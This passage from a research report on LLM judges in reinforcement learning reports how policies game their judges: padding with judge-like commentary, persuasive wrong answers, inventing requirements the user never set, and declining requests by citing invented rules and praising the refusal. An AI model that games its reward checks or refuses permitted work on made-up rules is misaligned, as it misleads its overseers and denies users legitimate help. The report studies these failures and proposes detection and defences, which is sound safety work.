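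The products also determine how many judge calls each answer gets. To minimise the worst error, the developer divides the calls in proportion to the products. In this example, the difficult answer's product is 3 and the easy one's is 0.5, so the split is 6 to 1. To minimise the average squared error, the developer divides the calls in proportion to the square roots of the products, which gives a split of about 2.4 to 1.

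An adaptive version first has every judge score every answer several times to estimate the variances. It beat equal allocation in simulations with 1,000 answers and ten judges, and in a test that resampled stored HelpSteer2 scores from three judges. All three judges had the same price in the HelpSteer2 test, so only the simulations tested the effect of different prices.

The rule assumes that all the judges would give an answer the same average score if asked often enough. Real judges' averages differ, and the rule would favor a cheap judge that gives every answer a 7, because its variance is zero. Lee and colleagues suggest that differences between the judges' averages may explain why the error on HelpSteer2 levelled off above zero. The exploratory phase also takes many calls for a small group. With three judges and eight answers, it takes at least 48, because each judge must score each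 answer twice to estimate a variance.

A more direct test of a cheap judge for training is how much the policy improves. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses this test to compare judges at different prices on rubric-scored tasks from three professional fields, and concludes that training works despite the judges' errors. It does not choose the judge separately for each answer.

### Large savings and false confidence

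*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses each judge call by how much it should reduce uncertainty about a final summary statistic. In one experiment, two judges rated 100 answers from 1 to 5, and the aim was to count the answers that a judge would rate 5 more than 75 percent of the time. Once an answer is clearly above or below that threshold, more calls on it add little information, so the method moves to answers still in doubt.

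The first statistical model kept a separate probability for each of the five scores. With this model, adaptive allocation needed 81 to 88 percent fewer calls to match the final accuracy of equal allocation. After an average of 20 calls per answer, its 90 percent intervals contained the true count in 98 to 100 percent of runs.

The second model assumed that each answer has one underlying quality and that the judge's scores cluster around it. But one judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave some answers mostly very high or very low scores, with few in between. Adaptive allocation concentrated its calls on these answers, which fitted the model worst. The 90 percent intervals then contained the true count in only 13 to 23 percent of runs. The additional calls had narrowed the intervals around a wrong count, and the intervals alone did not reveal this error. Kher and colleagues could detect it because they simulated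 the calls from each judge's score probabilities and therefore knew the true count.

Adaptive allocation can also save little when all the prompts behave alike. In another of their experiments, a model refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With a threshold of 95 percent refusals, adaptive allocation saved nothing, because almost every request needed many samples to show that its refusal rate was above the threshold. With thresholds of 80 percent or less, it saved 54 to 84 percent.

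Choosing prompts by a poor measure of uncertainty can be worse than choosing them at random. Landesberg tested using expensive reference labels on the prompts where a judge's preference was weakest. The variance of the resulting estimate was 1.2 times as high as with randomly chosen prompts when the budget covered 25 percent of all prompts, and twice as high at 50 percent. The prompts with the weakest preferences were not the ones with the most uncertain outcomes. An ideal allocation, which used the reference labels themselves, would have cut the variance by 45 percent at the smaller budget and 77 percent at the larger one.

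### What is untested for training

None of these studies of repeated scoring trained a policy with its allocation rule. The closest training work allocates sampled answers instead of judge calls, on tasks with automatic rewards. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the policy's predicted success rate on each prompt to decide how many answers to sample. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) considers several goals for the same decision, such as raising the lowest reward variance in a batch.

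Savings in evaluation may not carry over, because a policy update doesn't need every score to be equally precise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the chance that an answer's advantage has the right sign when the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. If the answer's true reward differs from the group's mean by Δ, and the software averages n scores for each answer, the chance is

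Φ(Δ√n / (σ√(1 − 1/N))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of one score. The table applies this to a group of eight.

| Distance from the mean, Δ/σ | Right sign, one call | Right sign, four calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 70% |
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | over 99.9% |

All three answers have the same score variance, so a variance-based rule would give them the same number of calls. But repeated calls help most when an answer's true distance from the average is about as large as the noise. At a distance of 2, one call is nearly always enough. At 0.25, the sign is still wrong 30 percent of the time after four calls, and the mistake matters less because the answer is close to average.

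The variance rule is even less suitable for pairwise comparisons. If one answer wins with probability p, the verdict has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when the better answer wins 90 percent of the time. Allocating calls in proportion to variance would give nearly three times as many to the even match, where the policy has least to learn.

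## How do policies exploit a judge during training?

The policy changes in response to the judge during training, so a mistake by the judge that affects one answer in a hundred at the start can affect nearly all of them by the end. So far, this report has treated such mistakes only as noise to average out or a fixed bias to correct. The mistakes can spread this way even when the judge scores every answer or compares every pair, and any risk from adaptive pairing would be additional.

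### How a rare error becomes common

Sampled answers differ in tone, length, layout and many other features. If the judge overrates a feature, answers that have it get higher advantages on average, and the update makes the feature more common.

Suppose a feature adds nothing to quality, but an answer with it wins 70 percent of comparisons against equally good answers without it. The table shows the expected win rates as the feature spreads.

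| Share of answers with the feature | Win rate with it | Win rate without it | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The feature spreads slowly at first, because when 1 percent of answers have it, only about 8 percent of groups of eight contain it. Answers with the feature have a win rate 0.2 higher than answers without it, however common it becomes. The reward curve stays flat because win rates always average one half.

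An exploit can also carry over to new prompts more easily than a skill. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems with either a judge's reward or a reward for correct results. The judge's reward was almost as high on unseen problems as on training problems, while the reward for correct results was much lower on unseen problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from question to question than the mathematics does.

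### Judged reward rises while accuracy does not

Mathematics is useful for studying exploits because researchers can hide the correct results from the judge and use them to measure the policy's true accuracy. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged one solution at a time from a stronger policy. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at about 73 percent and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The policy had learned to add text that imitated the judge's commentary. This text appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. Averaging eight votes per solution to compute the reward did not prevent the exploit.

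In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a larger gap when Qwen3-4B judged its own answers to school math problems and trained on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, so padding does not explain the result. When Zhou rewarded correct results instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed.

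If a policy has accuracy a, and the judge accepts a share F of wrong answers and rejects a share M of correct ones, the judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)F − aM.

This can never be more than 1 − a, so a policy has the most room to exploit the judge on tasks it usually fails. Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from reasoning at length. With reasoning allowed, accuracy before training was 84 percent and the gap after training was only 9 points.

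Exploitation also depends on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs developed the exploit and two did not.

### Does a more capable judge help?

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether exploitation depends on the judge's ability or on how far that ability exceeds the policy's. The study used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics, pairing them with eight judges in 12 combinations. Each judge scored one solution at a time, without seeing the correct answer and without reasoning before its verdict.

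Wang measured a judge's initial ability by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The measure of exploitation is the fooled fraction,

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F is the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts and F₀ is that share before training. If F rises from 20 to 60 percent, the fooled fraction is 0.5. The table shows seven of the combinations.

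| Judge | Policy size | AUC before training | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% to 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% to 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% to 21% |
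| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% to 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% to 61% |

Within each model family, policies fooled the larger judge less. Across all 12 combinations, the final fooled fraction correlated with the judge's AUC at −0.69. Its correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, and the margin of error included zero.

The 3B judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner with the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge did with the 1.5B policy, even though the 3B judge had the larger advantage over its policy. This suggests that the gap between judge and policy doesn't determine how quickly a judge is fooled, but 12 combinations with two to four runs each are too few to rule out an effect. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges supervising strong policies.

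No combination raised average accuracy on unseen problems by more than 4 points. Rewarding correct results in the same setup raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, which suggests that the judge limited its improvement. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judge.

### Predicting the first exploit

A judge may have many weaknesses, but training can reinforce only those that the policy happens to sample. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

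exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 3 percent of answers and that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 4.6 rewarded answers per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5 percent of answers has an exposure of only 1.2, even though the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time.

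Lyu and colleagues tested this measure with seven judges that accepted or rejected single answers after seeing the correct result. They studied 14 known patterns that contain no real mathematical work, and recorded each pattern's exposure before training. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in only two. Exposure also predicted the first exploit in six further runs designed so that one of these two factors alone would predict the wrong pattern.

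Lyu and colleagues added the exploit patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data because only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy contained one. Runs without the added patterns developed no exploit in 300 steps. The study shows which of several available exploits becomes dominant, but not how often exploits arise naturally. Exposure measured before training also did not predict later changes. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced the first exploit, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement during training.

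The policies learned all their exploits on hard problems. The judges accepted only about a fifth of answers to these problems, so an accepted exploit scored well above its group's average and got a large advantage. On easy problems, the judges accepted nearly two thirds of answers, and the advantage was about 2.6 times smaller.

Comparisons may lack this protection, because a judge that must pick winners will rank eight answers even when all of them are correct. An answer with a feature that sways the judge can then receive a full-sized advantage. Neither Wang nor Lyu and colleagues trained with comparisons.

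### Why comparisons give irrelevant features more influence

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how much irrelevant features sway a judge when it compares two answers and when it scores each one separately. Four judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families first compared or scored pairs of answers to ordinary prompts. A language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The rewrite reversed the preference in about 35 percent of cases with comparison but only 9 percent with separate scoring. The figures for assertive tone alone were almost the same.

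The rewriting model was much newer than most of the models that wrote the answers, so it may have genuinely improved some of them. The experiment had no neutral rewrite to check for this. Coarse scores are also harder to reverse, whether or not they are accurate.

Another of their tests, which used instructions with three formatting rules that a program could check, answers part of this objection. When an answer that broke one or two rules was given an assertive tone, the judges became much less accurate at comparing it with an answer that followed all three, but their scores stayed about as accurate.

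When both answers followed every rule, the judges gave them equal scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases. In comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent, although the instructions allowed ties. Much of the effect arises because judges almost always pick a winner when comparing answers. Suppose a judge would rate two equally good answers 5.9 and 6.1 only because of their tone. Rounded to whole numbers, both score 6, but in a comparison the more assertive answer wins. If the other answer were better by a full point, tone would not change the result, so irrelevant features matter most when answers are similar in quality.

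Yagubyan's judges also picked winners between answers they had scored almost equally. But such choices can reflect real differences, as they did for most of the tied answers in Landesberg's test.

Scoring protects less against rewarding tone if the software keeps fractions, for instance by averaging repeated scores. Ratings of 5.9 and 6.1 then no longer round to a tie, and GRPO magnifies the small bonus for tone when the scores in a group are close together.

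Tripathi and colleagues used judges from 2024. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that comparing answers amplifies judges' preference for wordy and authoritative ones. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested some newer judges on pairs with the same content but different formatting, and on pairs where one answer was a longer version of the other. The table shows how much more often each judge preferred the formatted or longer answer than the alternative, where 0 means no preference and 1 means it always did.

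| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Irrelevant features therefore still swayed comparisons by 2025 models, but the judges differed in which features they preferred. Soumik did not have the judges score single answers, so the study does not show whether the gap between 35 and 9 percent persists.

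### Training on comparisons

In a preliminary run by Kenton and colleagues, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared solutions than when it made the same number of judgments on single solutions. They had expected comparisons to make exploitation harder, because a correct solution might expose the faults in a wrong one. Comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, which depended on more than correctness.

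*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* covers both formats on general prompts. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference for quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the judges scored answers without reasoning beforehand, the policies trained with them came to earn nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference model collapsed. Using larger judges delayed this collapse but did not prevent it.

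A judge's agreement with the reference model before training did not predict how well the policy trained with it would do. A 14B judge that didn't reason had an agreement score of 87.8, compared with 85.9 for a 4B judge that did. Yet the policy trained with the 14B judge collapsed, while the one trained with the 4B judge scored well with the reference model.

The policy achieved that success by exploiting the reference model. It had learned to decline requests by citing invented rules and then to praise its own refusal. The reference model rated these answers highly, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against them. Policies trained with reasoning judges that had not learned from the reference model's reasoning did not achieve this apparent success and collapsed in the usual way. This suggests that the other judges had inherited some of the reference model's weaknesses.

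When the rewards were all-pairs win rates, the policy trained with a reasoning judge also learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. This exploit makes the competing answer look worse, so it is particularly suited to comparisons. On the harder prompts in Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, this policy scored 86.2 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a policy trained on scores. The two training judges differed in size, so the use of comparisons instead of scores may not account for the whole difference.

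In image generation, however, Wang and colleagues, who developed Pref-GRPO, found that converting a pointwise judge's scores into win rates greatly reduced a drift towards dark images. Only the reward calculation changed, and the judge still scored one image at a time. A win rate limits how much an image can gain from an inflated score. This benefit does not require the judge to see two outputs together, the setup in which Tripathi and colleagues found greater sensitivity to irrelevant features.

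### Detecting an exploit

Exploits often transfer between judges, so evaluating the trained policy with a different judge may not catch them. Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B policy's wrong answers to other judges. Over the course of training, the share that Llama-3.1-8B accepted rose from 48 to 57 percent, and the share that Gemma-3-12B accepted rose from 76 to 92 percent. The share that all three judges on a panel from different families accepted rose from 44 to 55 percent. When that panel provided the training reward, the share of wrong answers that fooled a fourth judge, not used in training, still rose from 56 to 85 percent.

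Exploits learned against one judge do not always transfer to another. In Wang's experiments, exploits learned against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those learned against stronger Qwen judges partly fooled it. A second judge may therefore be better at catching exploits of a weak judge than of a strong one.

A developer can check the judge more reliably by including some tasks with known results, hiding those results from the judge, and tracking the share of wrong answers it accepts. This can reveal an exploit that works on all kinds of prompts, but not one that works only on tasks without known results, such as essays or travel plans.

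Zhou also had the judge commit to its own solution before assessing the policy's. With this method, the judge accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when its instructions only told it to recompute the result. The method requires a judge that can solve the task and a result that can be matched exactly. On programming problems, a small judge that usually failed the task became slightly easier to fool.

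Kenton and colleagues instead trained a critic to argue against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked about 2 points higher than in the baseline and stayed near its peak. However, without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the same judge by writing at length.

Open-ended tasks need human checks. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. The two people preferred the formatted answer 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. A developer could run the same test on any feature that becomes more common during training, using answers from the current policy with the feature added or removed.

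## Does adaptive pairing give a policy new ways to exploit its judge?

A policy can exploit a judge under any schedule of comparisons, because the judge favours answers with the exploit whatever they are compared with. An adaptive schedule could make this worse by giving an exploit a larger advantage than a round-robin would, or by rewarding a feature that gains nothing in a round-robin. This could plausibly happen in five ways. They are supported only by arguments, invented examples and some indirect evidence, because no published experiment appears to have trained policies with the same judge under adaptive and round-robin schedules and compared their exploits.

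### Strong exploits and gambles in a knockout

Suppose one answer in a group of eight has a feature that wins it 90 percent of its matches against any opponent. If the reward is the number of wins in a knockout, this answer earns 2.44 on average and each of the others earns 0.65. If the reward is the win rate in a round-robin, the averages are 0.90 and 0.44. The gap is much larger in the knockout, but the knockout's rewards are also more spread out, and GRPO divides by that spread, which reduces the difference between the two formats.

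The table shows the exploit's average advantage after the division. In the round-robins, the judge either guesses between the other seven answers or ranks them consistently. The figures for random pairs and knockouts are the same in both cases.

| Exploit's chance of winning a match | Four random pairs | Knockout | Round-robin, judge guesses among the rest | Round-robin, judge ranks the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
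| 60% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.48 | 1.76 | 1.27 |

The knockout gives the strong exploit 17 percent more reward than a round-robin does if the judge can rank the other answers, but 16 percent less if it can't. It gives the weak exploit less in both cases. The knockout therefore magnifies only strong exploits, and only in groups whose other answers clearly differ. Late in training, when a policy's answers are similar, a round-robin may reward the same strong exploit more than a knockout would.

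A clearer problem is an exploit that sometimes backfires. Suppose a bold style wins 90 percent of its matches on half the prompts and 10 percent on the rest. In a round-robin, the gains and losses cancel, so its average advantage is zero. A knockout favours risky styles, and there its average advantage is +0.38. Ordinary training could find such a style without any information about the schedule. Basing the reward on finishing places, with tied answers sharing the average of their places, would cut the advantage to 0.22. Using four random pairs would remove the advantage.

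### An anchor that moves with the policy

In ArenaRL, the anchor is the current policy's greedy answer, so the judge compares every other answer in the group with one predictable answer. This should make it easier for the policy to learn the trick of inventing requirements that the anchor does not meet, because the anchor's omissions will recur.

The choice of anchor matters most when the judge's preferences form a cycle. Suppose a policy writes in style A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 percent of the time, and two answers in the same style are evenly matched.

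| Style | Win rate against random answers from the policy | Win rate against an anchor in style A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 62% | 90% |

C is only 4 points ahead of A against random opponents but 40 points ahead against the anchor, so training with the anchor shifts quickly towards C. Once C is the most common style, the anchor will probably use it too, and training will then favour B. The policy can keep changing style in this way without writing better answers.

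Zhang and colleagues limit the problem by using the anchor comparisons mainly to seed the knockout, so an answer that is good only at beating the anchor still has to win its later matches. Designs that compute the whole reward from anchor comparisons lack this safeguard.

### Cycles, seeding and the number of matches

Seeding can still decide the result when there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. In a round-robin, A, B and C tie with two wins each, and each gets an advantage of +0.58. In a knockout, whichever answer meets D in the first round wins the tournament. If A meets D, for example, then B beats C in the other match and A beats B in the final.

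With a random draw, A, B and C are equally likely to meet D. A seeded draw pairs the top seed with the bottom seed, so if D is the bottom seed, the top seed always wins. The top seed then gets an advantage of +1.51, while D and one of the other two answers each get −0.90. An answer with a feature that sways only the seeding comparisons could therefore win the tournament despite being no better than two of its rivals.

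A policy could benefit from this only if the same kind of answer held the same place in the cycle on many prompts. Cycles caused by random errors favour no particular kind of answer, so their effects average out. No study has shown how many of a judge's cycles depend on a feature that a policy could learn.

The live-opponent scheme of Zhou and colleagues also lets an answer affect how many matches it gets. The scheme starts judging answers as they finish, so an answer's length largely determines when its matches begin. An early answer that wins becomes the "best" live opponent and keeps meeting new answers, while a late one has only three matches. The Bradley-Terry fit adjusts for the choice of opponents, but its penalty on large strengths has less effect on an answer with more matches. If an answer wins every match against opponents of average strength, and each win counts fully, its strength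 is 1.29 after three matches and 1.87 after seven.

This could make an exploit earn more reward in a short answer than in a long one. Comparing the average advantage of early and late finishers among answers of similar quality would reveal this effect. Brevity alone does not raise the reward, because a weak answer that finishes early can become the "worst" live opponent and collect extra losses.

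### When the policy's results decide which reward applies

In Reasoning Arena, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and a judge ranks the answers only if all the marks are the same. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is wrong but persuasive. If the other seven are also wrong, the judge decides, and the persuasive answer might get an advantage of 1.76, as in the earlier round-robin example. If k of the others are right, the checker gives it

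−√(k / (8 − k)).

The table averages over these outcomes.

| Pass rate of the other answers | Chance that the judge decides | Average advantage of the persuasive wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | +1.61 |
| 5% | 70% | +1.11 |
| 10% | 48% | +0.61 |
| 20% | 21% | −0.05 |
| 50% | 1% | −0.91 |

The exploit increases the policy's reward until the policy solves the problem about one time in five. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern with judges of single answers, where exploits took hold only on hard problems. The exploit could also reinforce itself. If a policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of its groups are all wrong. If half its answers then become persuasive failures, that share rises to 66 percent, and the judge decides more often.

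The policy has no incentive to fail on purpose, because a single correct answer in an otherwise wrong group gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible. On problems with a checker, this routing is safer than judging every group, which would give the exploit +1.76 at every pass rate. The exploit did not dominate in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where benchmark scores rose, but a weaker judge might be easier to exploit. Capping the judge's contribution, as Wu and colleagues did at 0.15 for software agents, would reduce the gain from the exploit.

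### Early stopping and confident mistakes

Some schemes stop comparing two answers once one has a clear lead, so they can need fewer judge calls to accept an exploit than to accept a small but real improvement. If the rule requires a lead of two verdicts, an exploit that wins 90 percent of independent calls wins the comparison 98.8 percent of the time, after an average of 2.4 calls. A slightly better answer that wins 60 percent of calls wins the comparison 69 percent of the time, after an average of 3.8 calls.

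More comparisons from the same judge would not correct the exploit, because the judge prefers answers that use it. The scheme does harm when it treats a quick result as reliable and saves its better checks for uncertain cases. AERO, for instance, trains on its small reward models' prediction when they agree, so an answer with a feature that all of them favor might never reach the judge. The judge disagreed with about a quarter of AERO's confident labels, so there are errors for the policy to exploit if it can produce them reliably.

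This exploit depends on avoiding the judge, unlike the exploits that a knockout magnifies. Ordinary training could find it, because the policy is rewarded for the small models' shared mistakes without having to predict which comparisons go to the judge. Sending the judge a random share of the cases the small models are confident about, and training them on its verdicts, could correct these mistakes.

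### Why losing on purpose does not pay

In a Swiss tournament, a player who loses early then meets weaker opponents. Chess players call a deliberate early loss the Swiss gambit. *The Swiss Gambit* (Cseh, Führlich and Lenzner, 2023) gives an example with eight players and three rounds, in which the fourth-best player deliberately loses the first match and finishes one point and one place higher than if they had played honestly.

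They then simulated 1,000 tournaments of 32 players and five rounds, using the official chess pairing rules. When ratings and colours fully determined every result, a tournament offered an average of 12 chances for a profitable gambit, with an average gain of a little over two places per chance. With 11 rounds, the average was 54 chances.

These chances almost disappeared when match results were drawn at random, using probabilities based on nearly 4 million real games. To find them, the player simulated the rest of the tournament 200 times for each result they could choose, and threw a match only if this gave a significantly better finish. Even then, the average change in final place was about zero. With simpler ways of choosing when to lose, players dropped places on average.

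An answer in a training group can't use this strategy because it is complete before the tournament starts, so it cannot be weak in one round and strong in the next. The policy wrote it without knowing its opponents or their results. A flaw that loses the first match will usually count against the answer in later matches too. In a three-round Swiss tournament of eight answers, a first-round loss also rules out first place if the judge always picks a winner, because one answer always finishes with three wins.

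The closest equivalent to a gambit is a fixed feature that makes an answer lose to strong answers but beat weak ones by more than its quality justifies. This would require the kind of consistent preference cycle described above, but the policy would not have to decide to lose.

### What corrupted verdicts cost a dueling bandit

Research on dueling bandits covers the worst case of misleading feedback, in which an adversary can change the results of some comparisons. The total amount of corruption is C, and the goal is still to keep the learner's regret low.

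In Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, the regret over T rounds is at most

Σ (4 ln T + 12)/Δₖ + smaller terms + 2C.

Here Δₖ is how far the best option's chance of beating option k exceeds one half, and C is the number of changes to the best option's results against the others. For eight options and 215,040 comparisons, with the best option winning 70 percent of its comparisons, the part of the bound without C is about 2,200. About 1,100 corrupted results would double the bound. The bound for an earlier algorithm multiplied C by K²/Δ, where K is the number of options and Δ is the smallest gap. That factor is 320 in this example, ignoring constants.

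Saha and Gaillard also ran simulations in which 20 or 40 percent of verdicts flipped at random. Their algorithm did best, but every algorithm got worse as more verdicts flipped. The bound gives no useful guarantee at those levels, because total regret can never exceed T/2 (half a point per round), and the 2C term alone reaches T/2 once C is a quarter of T.

In Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, the learner uses d features to carry what it learns from one prompt to another, and the adversary sees both the chosen pair and the true verdict before deciding whether to flip it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is

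d√T + dC,

and they prove that no algorithm can do better. Their algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when its current estimates say little about that pair, because a false verdict could then shift those estimates a long way.

To set these weights, the learner needs an upper limit on C. A limit of about √T adds very little regret, and the guarantee holds as long as C stays within it, but regret can grow in proportion to T if C is higher. For 215,040 comparisons, √T is 464, or 0.2 percent of the total. An exploit that decided one comparison in ten would corrupt about 21,500, far more than that limit.

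The timing of the corruption also matters. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary bandits, which return a numerical reward for one option at a time. An adversary who acts before the choice adds regret proportional to C, while one who acts after seeing the choice adds K times as much. Picking options at random protects only against the first kind. The robust algorithm widens its margin of error by C/n for an option it has tried n times. If C is 20 and n is 100, it needs an extra margin of 0.2 before it can drop the option. An exploit resembles the second kind of adversary because it is in the answer whichever pair the schedule picks.

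Corruption can cause high regret even if it fades over time. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies errors that shrink in proportion to t^(ρ−1), where t is the round and ρ is between 0 and 1. It proves that worst-case regret over T rounds still grows at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ. With ρ = 0.75, the error falls to a tenth of its original size by round 10,000, but regret can still grow as T^0.75.

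Training usually makes an exploit more common. Without a fixed limit on this corruption, C can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, and the guarantees then allow regret to grow in proportion too. An exploit also differs from the sort of corruption these algorithms defend against. Di and colleagues' weights reduce the influence of unfamiliar comparisons, but an exploit soon appears in many familiar ones. If the judge always prefers the exploit, its verdicts are consistent and the estimates seem certain, so the learner would need outside evidence of quality to recognise the error.

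### The closest training evidence

Yang and colleagues did not measure exploits directly, but their test with an unseen judge gives some indirect evidence. They tested the all-pairs policy and four policies trained on tournaments in groups of four. The table shows each policy's gain over the untrained model after one pass through the training prompts.

| Reward design | Gain, training judge | Gain, unseen judge |
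|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 14.1 | 21.4 |
| 1 tournament | 16.7 | 24.5 |
| 2 tournaments | 17.9 | 27.9 |
| 3 tournaments | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| 4 tournaments | 17.8 | 28.9 |

When the judge changed, all four tournament-trained policies did better relative to the all-pairs policy, although one did so by less than a point. They should have done worse relative to it if they had learned more tricks from the tournaments that worked only on the training judge.

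This is mild evidence against a large extra risk from such tournaments. Each design had only one training run. The two judges come from the same model family, and an exploit that works on both would raise the numbers in both columns. The test did not cover two-answer knockouts, policy-generated anchors, Swiss pairing or early stopping.

A judge's preferences about presentation can have a large effect on rewards, as one published example from the training data shows. Two reports on the same research question got tournament rewards of 1 and 0, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the lower-scoring report's weaker organisation and awkward phrasing. Rescaling gave the higher-scoring report the full reward even though it had only three wins. Winning both of its knockouts would have given it six.

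### Defences for adaptive schemes

Random pairing prevents several of these ways to exploit the judge without requiring more comparisons. If the pairing does not depend on the answers and the reward is the share of matches won, an exploit earns the same average reward as in a round-robin. Seeding then has no effect, and a gamble that wins half its matches on average gains nothing. Random pairing does not reduce the judge's bias toward the exploit, so it removes only the part of the problem that adaptive pairing adds.

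Occasional round-robins can measure how much an adaptive schedule itself favours certain answers. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among candidate solutions, collected verdicts on all 780 pairs of 40 solutions for ten hard programming problems, then simulated random-pairing schemes 500 times per setting on the stored verdicts. A developer could do the same with training groups, replaying knockouts, Swiss tournaments and anchor designs without further judge calls. If answers with a certain feature get a higher average advantage from the adaptive schedule than from the round-robin, the schedule is favouring that feature.

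For a run of 7,680 groups with 14 comparisons each, running full round-robins on a random 1 percent of groups would add about 2 percent more comparisons. Those 77 groups contain 616 answers. If a fifth of the answers have the feature, the average advantage of that fifth has a standard error of roughly 0.09, which is small enough to detect a difference like the +0.38 in the gambling example. The replay cannot detect an exploit that gains equally under both schedules.

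A second judge helps if it does not share the first one's weakness. Suppose each match goes at random to one of two judges, and an answer that uses the exploit wins 90 percent of the time with the first judge and 50 percent with the second. Its chance of winning a match falls from 90 to 70 percent, and its advantage in a knockout falls from 1.48 to 0.62.

But judges often share their most confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. For 73 of one decision model's 84 most confident errors, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. In a test on medical questions, the language models repeated another decision model's wrong verdicts 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent expected by chance. A second judge should therefore evaluate a random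 sample of all comparisons, including those the first judge was confident about, and people should check some of the cases where both judges agree.

Banning an exploit after it appears may gain little time. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the first exploit to take hold. Another exploit replaced it, appearing only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Their judges scored single answers, but a policy trained on comparisons could switch exploits in the same way.

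A fixed anchor keeps the comparison target from shifting with the policy's latest style, though the policy can still learn whatever beats that particular answer. If each group instead uses an anchor picked at random from several sources, a trick that works against only one anchor earns less reward. Anchors of known quality can also help detect exploitation. If people prefer an anchor to the policy's answers but the judge increasingly picks the policy's answers, the judge's verdicts have stopped tracking quality.
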